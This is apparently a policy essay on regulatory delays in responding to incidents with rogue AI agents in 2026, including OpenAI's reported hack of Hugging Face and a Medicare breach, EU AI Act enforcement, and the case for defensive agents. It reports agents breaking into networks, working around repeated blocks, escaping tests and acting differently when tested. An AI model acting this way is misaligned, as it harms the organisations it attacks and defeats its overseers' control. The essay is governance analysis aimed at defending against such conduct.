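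In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had attacked three organisations during tests. European Commission officials said both companies had told them before the public knew, according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. But in November the commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and still lacked a full picture, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

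EU obligations for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in 2025, but the Commission could investigate and fine those developers only from 2 August 2026, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Its AI Office used these powers within a month by sending its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. On 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*.

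In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. On that timeline, proceedings would begin more than four months after the companies disclosed the attacks.

Laws and treaties take far longer. The EU AI Act took over three years to pass, according to Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance*. Its rules for high-risk systems were due in August 2026 but will now start in December 2027, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). In Illinois, audits start in 2028.

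Talks on autonomous weapons are moving even more slowly. In November 2026, countries meeting in Geneva agreed to keep working on a possible accord until 2028, without committing to binding rules. The Los Angeles Times article *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* reports that seven countries had proposed starting negotiations on a rule book, but the talks run by consensus, so any state can block a decision. Activists blamed Russia and the United States. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained that states had settled for talking "for the 14th year".

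The lag formula also gives the growth in agents' time horizon during each delay, if the doubling continues:

| Delay | Length | Growth if D = 7 | Growth if D = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models apply, but the Commission can't enforce them | 12 months | 3 times | 8 times |
| Postponement of the EU's high-risk rules | 16 months | 5 times | 16 times |
| Extension of the weapons talks | About 24 months | 11 times | 64 times |
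| Passing the EU AI Act | Over 36 months | Over 35 times | Over 500 times |

Negotiators who write a rule for the agents they know will probably apply it to very different ones. Rules that don't depend on how capable an agent is, such as a duty to report break-ins, should stay useful longer than capability thresholds.

### Which delays a tool could shorten

A tool that reads incoming email could have saved Services Australia at most a day and a half, which is how long OpenAI's message waited in an inbox that staff checked once a day. Even if the agency and the ministers' offices had acted on the email instantly, the prime minister's office would have heard nine days earlier, since the other 83 days of the delay passed before OpenAI wrote.

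Detecting the break-in would have saved much more. The agency had server logs, which its staff later searched to check OpenAI's account. Software that looked for odd requests in those logs might have raised an alarm in June. It might also have raised so many false alarms that staff ignored the real one, and the released documents don't show which is more likely. Without better detection, the government depends on the company to report a breach. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI hadn't emailed.

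Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI waited because it wanted to understand the facts first. A tool in a government office can't shorten that wait, but a mandatory reporting law could, and Australia is considering one for AI-related cyber incidents. A 72-hour deadline, for example, would have cut the time between OpenAI's internal record and its email from 29 days to three.

AI can help review records on a very large scale. OpenAI is using its models to help search around 50 petabytes of them for incidents, and has notified more than 100 organisations. The review costs over $500,000 a day. At that rate, the $30 million that America's CAISI had received since 2024 would last less than two months. A government would also need access to the records, which the company holds.

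In Europe, reading companies' replies may be part of the delay. Eleven weeks after the first requests, the Commission had all the replies from the leading companies and was still analysing them. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Software that splits each reply into claims and finds those that conflict with earlier statements could save the team a lot of time, though the Commission hasn't said how much of the eleven weeks it spent reading.

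Reading faster doesn't help officials check whether a company's claims are true. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter asking the EU to build the capacity to verify what developers declare about compute and evaluation results. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) argues that disclosure works for simple systems, such as software that predicts reoffending, but fails when a model can detect a test and behave differently during it. He compared only six governance arrangements, was the only person rating them, and couldn't separate the effect of capable AI from that of weak institutions. Still, the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that newer models are harder to monitor, which suggests regulators share the concern.

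Other delays come from disagreement. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) points out that the AI Act may not cover a model that escapes from a developer's tests, because the law exempts some research. AI can find the arguments on each side in minutes, but the Commission still has to take a position, and a court may have to decide whether that position is right. Legislators and diplomats also need time to bargain.

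Suppose a new rule takes 24 months, including six that officials spend on analysis and drafting, and AI reduces those six to almost nothing. The delay falls to about 18 months. If agents' time horizon doubles every four months, it then grows 23-fold before the rule starts instead of 64-fold. If it doubles every seven months, it grows 6-fold instead of 11-fold. These are large reductions, but about three-quarters of the delay remains.

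Tools help more when officials already have the legal power to act. The EU took more than four years to pass its law and bring the powers into force, but less than a month to use them. Legislators could therefore save more time by giving regulators broad powers to demand information and update technical rules than by drafting each new law faster. Critics of executive power would have good reason to ask for limits on those powers.

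### Whether governing agents requires agents

An AI tool that only answers questions leaves the response to a person, and agents can do a lot while that person is reading. More than 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack. If 700 agents each acted once every ten seconds and a duty officer needed 30 minutes to respond to an alert, the agents would take 126,000 actions in that time. The Medicare break-in happened between about four and five in the morning.

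The same problem affects monitoring at the companies that run models. Ansari notes that checking customers' identities is manageable when a few customers book large training runs. But when customers use a finished model, software may send huge numbers of small requests, too many for any office to review one at a time.

A system can respond automatically without being an agent. A government agency can decide in advance that the system will block a connection or take the website offline if a classifier finds a request suspicious enough. This is no longer purely non-agentic AI, because no person decides each case. But the system can take only one kind of action, which people chose beforehand and can reverse.

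Whether to allow this depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the chance that an alert is right, H the harm from waiting for a person, and C the cost of a needless shutdown. Acting automatically is better when p × H > (1 − p) × C, which means:

p > C / (C + H)

If closing a statistics portal for a few hours costs $1,000 and a break-in that continues until somebody responds costs $20,000, the system should close the portal even if only 5 percent of alerts are right. A needless shutdown of a hospital's patient records might do as much harm as an intruder, so at least half the alerts would have to be right to justify closing them.

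An intruding agent can find ways around fixed responses, as the Medicare agent did when it was repeatedly blocked. A defender may have to follow such an intruder through a network, guess what it will try next and change tactics. This is agentic work because it means pursuing a goal over many steps, and a person who approves every step may be too slow.

The summer's incidents are also the best argument against giving governments such agents. OpenAI and Anthropic build these systems, and both lost control of some of them. A government agency with less expertise probably wouldn't do any better, and its agent would have access to official networks, where a mistake or a planted instruction could do serious damage. An attacker could also provoke a defensive agent into shutting down services that people need.

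But most of a regulator's work isn't this urgent. Officials who question a company, judge its tests or decide on a fine can take days, and tools that only answer questions are enough to help them. Speed matters most in the networks where agents act, and the owners of those networks can respond faster than a regulator. A regulator could require AI companies to be able to stop their agents at once, and set security standards for public websites. It could test whether they comply without running an agent of its own. Agencies that protect government networks have the most plausible need for defensive agents.

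This mainly affects versions of the plan in which public bodies rely on non-agentic AI alone. Those bodies would learn more and write rules faster, but would still need somebody else to stop an agent in the middle of an attack. Forethought's proposal already allows agents that reduce risk. Aguirre's Gates would also allow a defensive agent that can do only one kind of work, since he wants to block only systems that are also general, though he would want strong guarantees of control.

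If agencies needed agents, the lag would also be longer, because they have adopted agents even more slowly than other AI tools. An agency could sensibly begin by running a detection tool for some months with permission only to raise alerts, and recording how often it is right. That record would provide the p in the formula, so the agency could then start automating responses that cause little disruption and are easy to reverse. It would also have some evidence for deciding whether an agent is worth the risk.

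### Measuring the delays

These arguments would be easier to settle if agencies measured their delays before and after adopting a tool. Each agency would record when an incident began, when staff noticed it, when they confirmed it, when someone with authority made a decision, and when that decision took effect. It would do this for at least a year on each side of the change, and researchers would collect the same dates from similar agencies that didn't adopt the tool. The effect of the tool is then:

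effect = (after − before, with the tool) − (after − before, without it)

Suppose the median time from notice to confirmation falls from five days to two at agencies with the tool, and from five to four at the others. The tool saved two of those three days, since the other agencies got a day faster without it. Medians are better than averages here because one 92-day case could outweigh twenty quick ones.

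An agency's records leave out incidents that nobody noticed. The Medicare breach would not have appeared in Services Australia's figures without OpenAI's email. Security testers should therefore use agents to stage break-ins at random times in a copy of the real system. Researchers would then know when each break-in started and could count the ones staff missed.

Regulators could record how long they take to analyse each company's reply and how many false or conflicting claims they find. They should also time the steps that follow. If a tool cuts the analysis from eleven weeks to two but officials still take four months to open a case, the regulator should spend its next budget on lawyers or ask for clearer powers before it buys a better tool.
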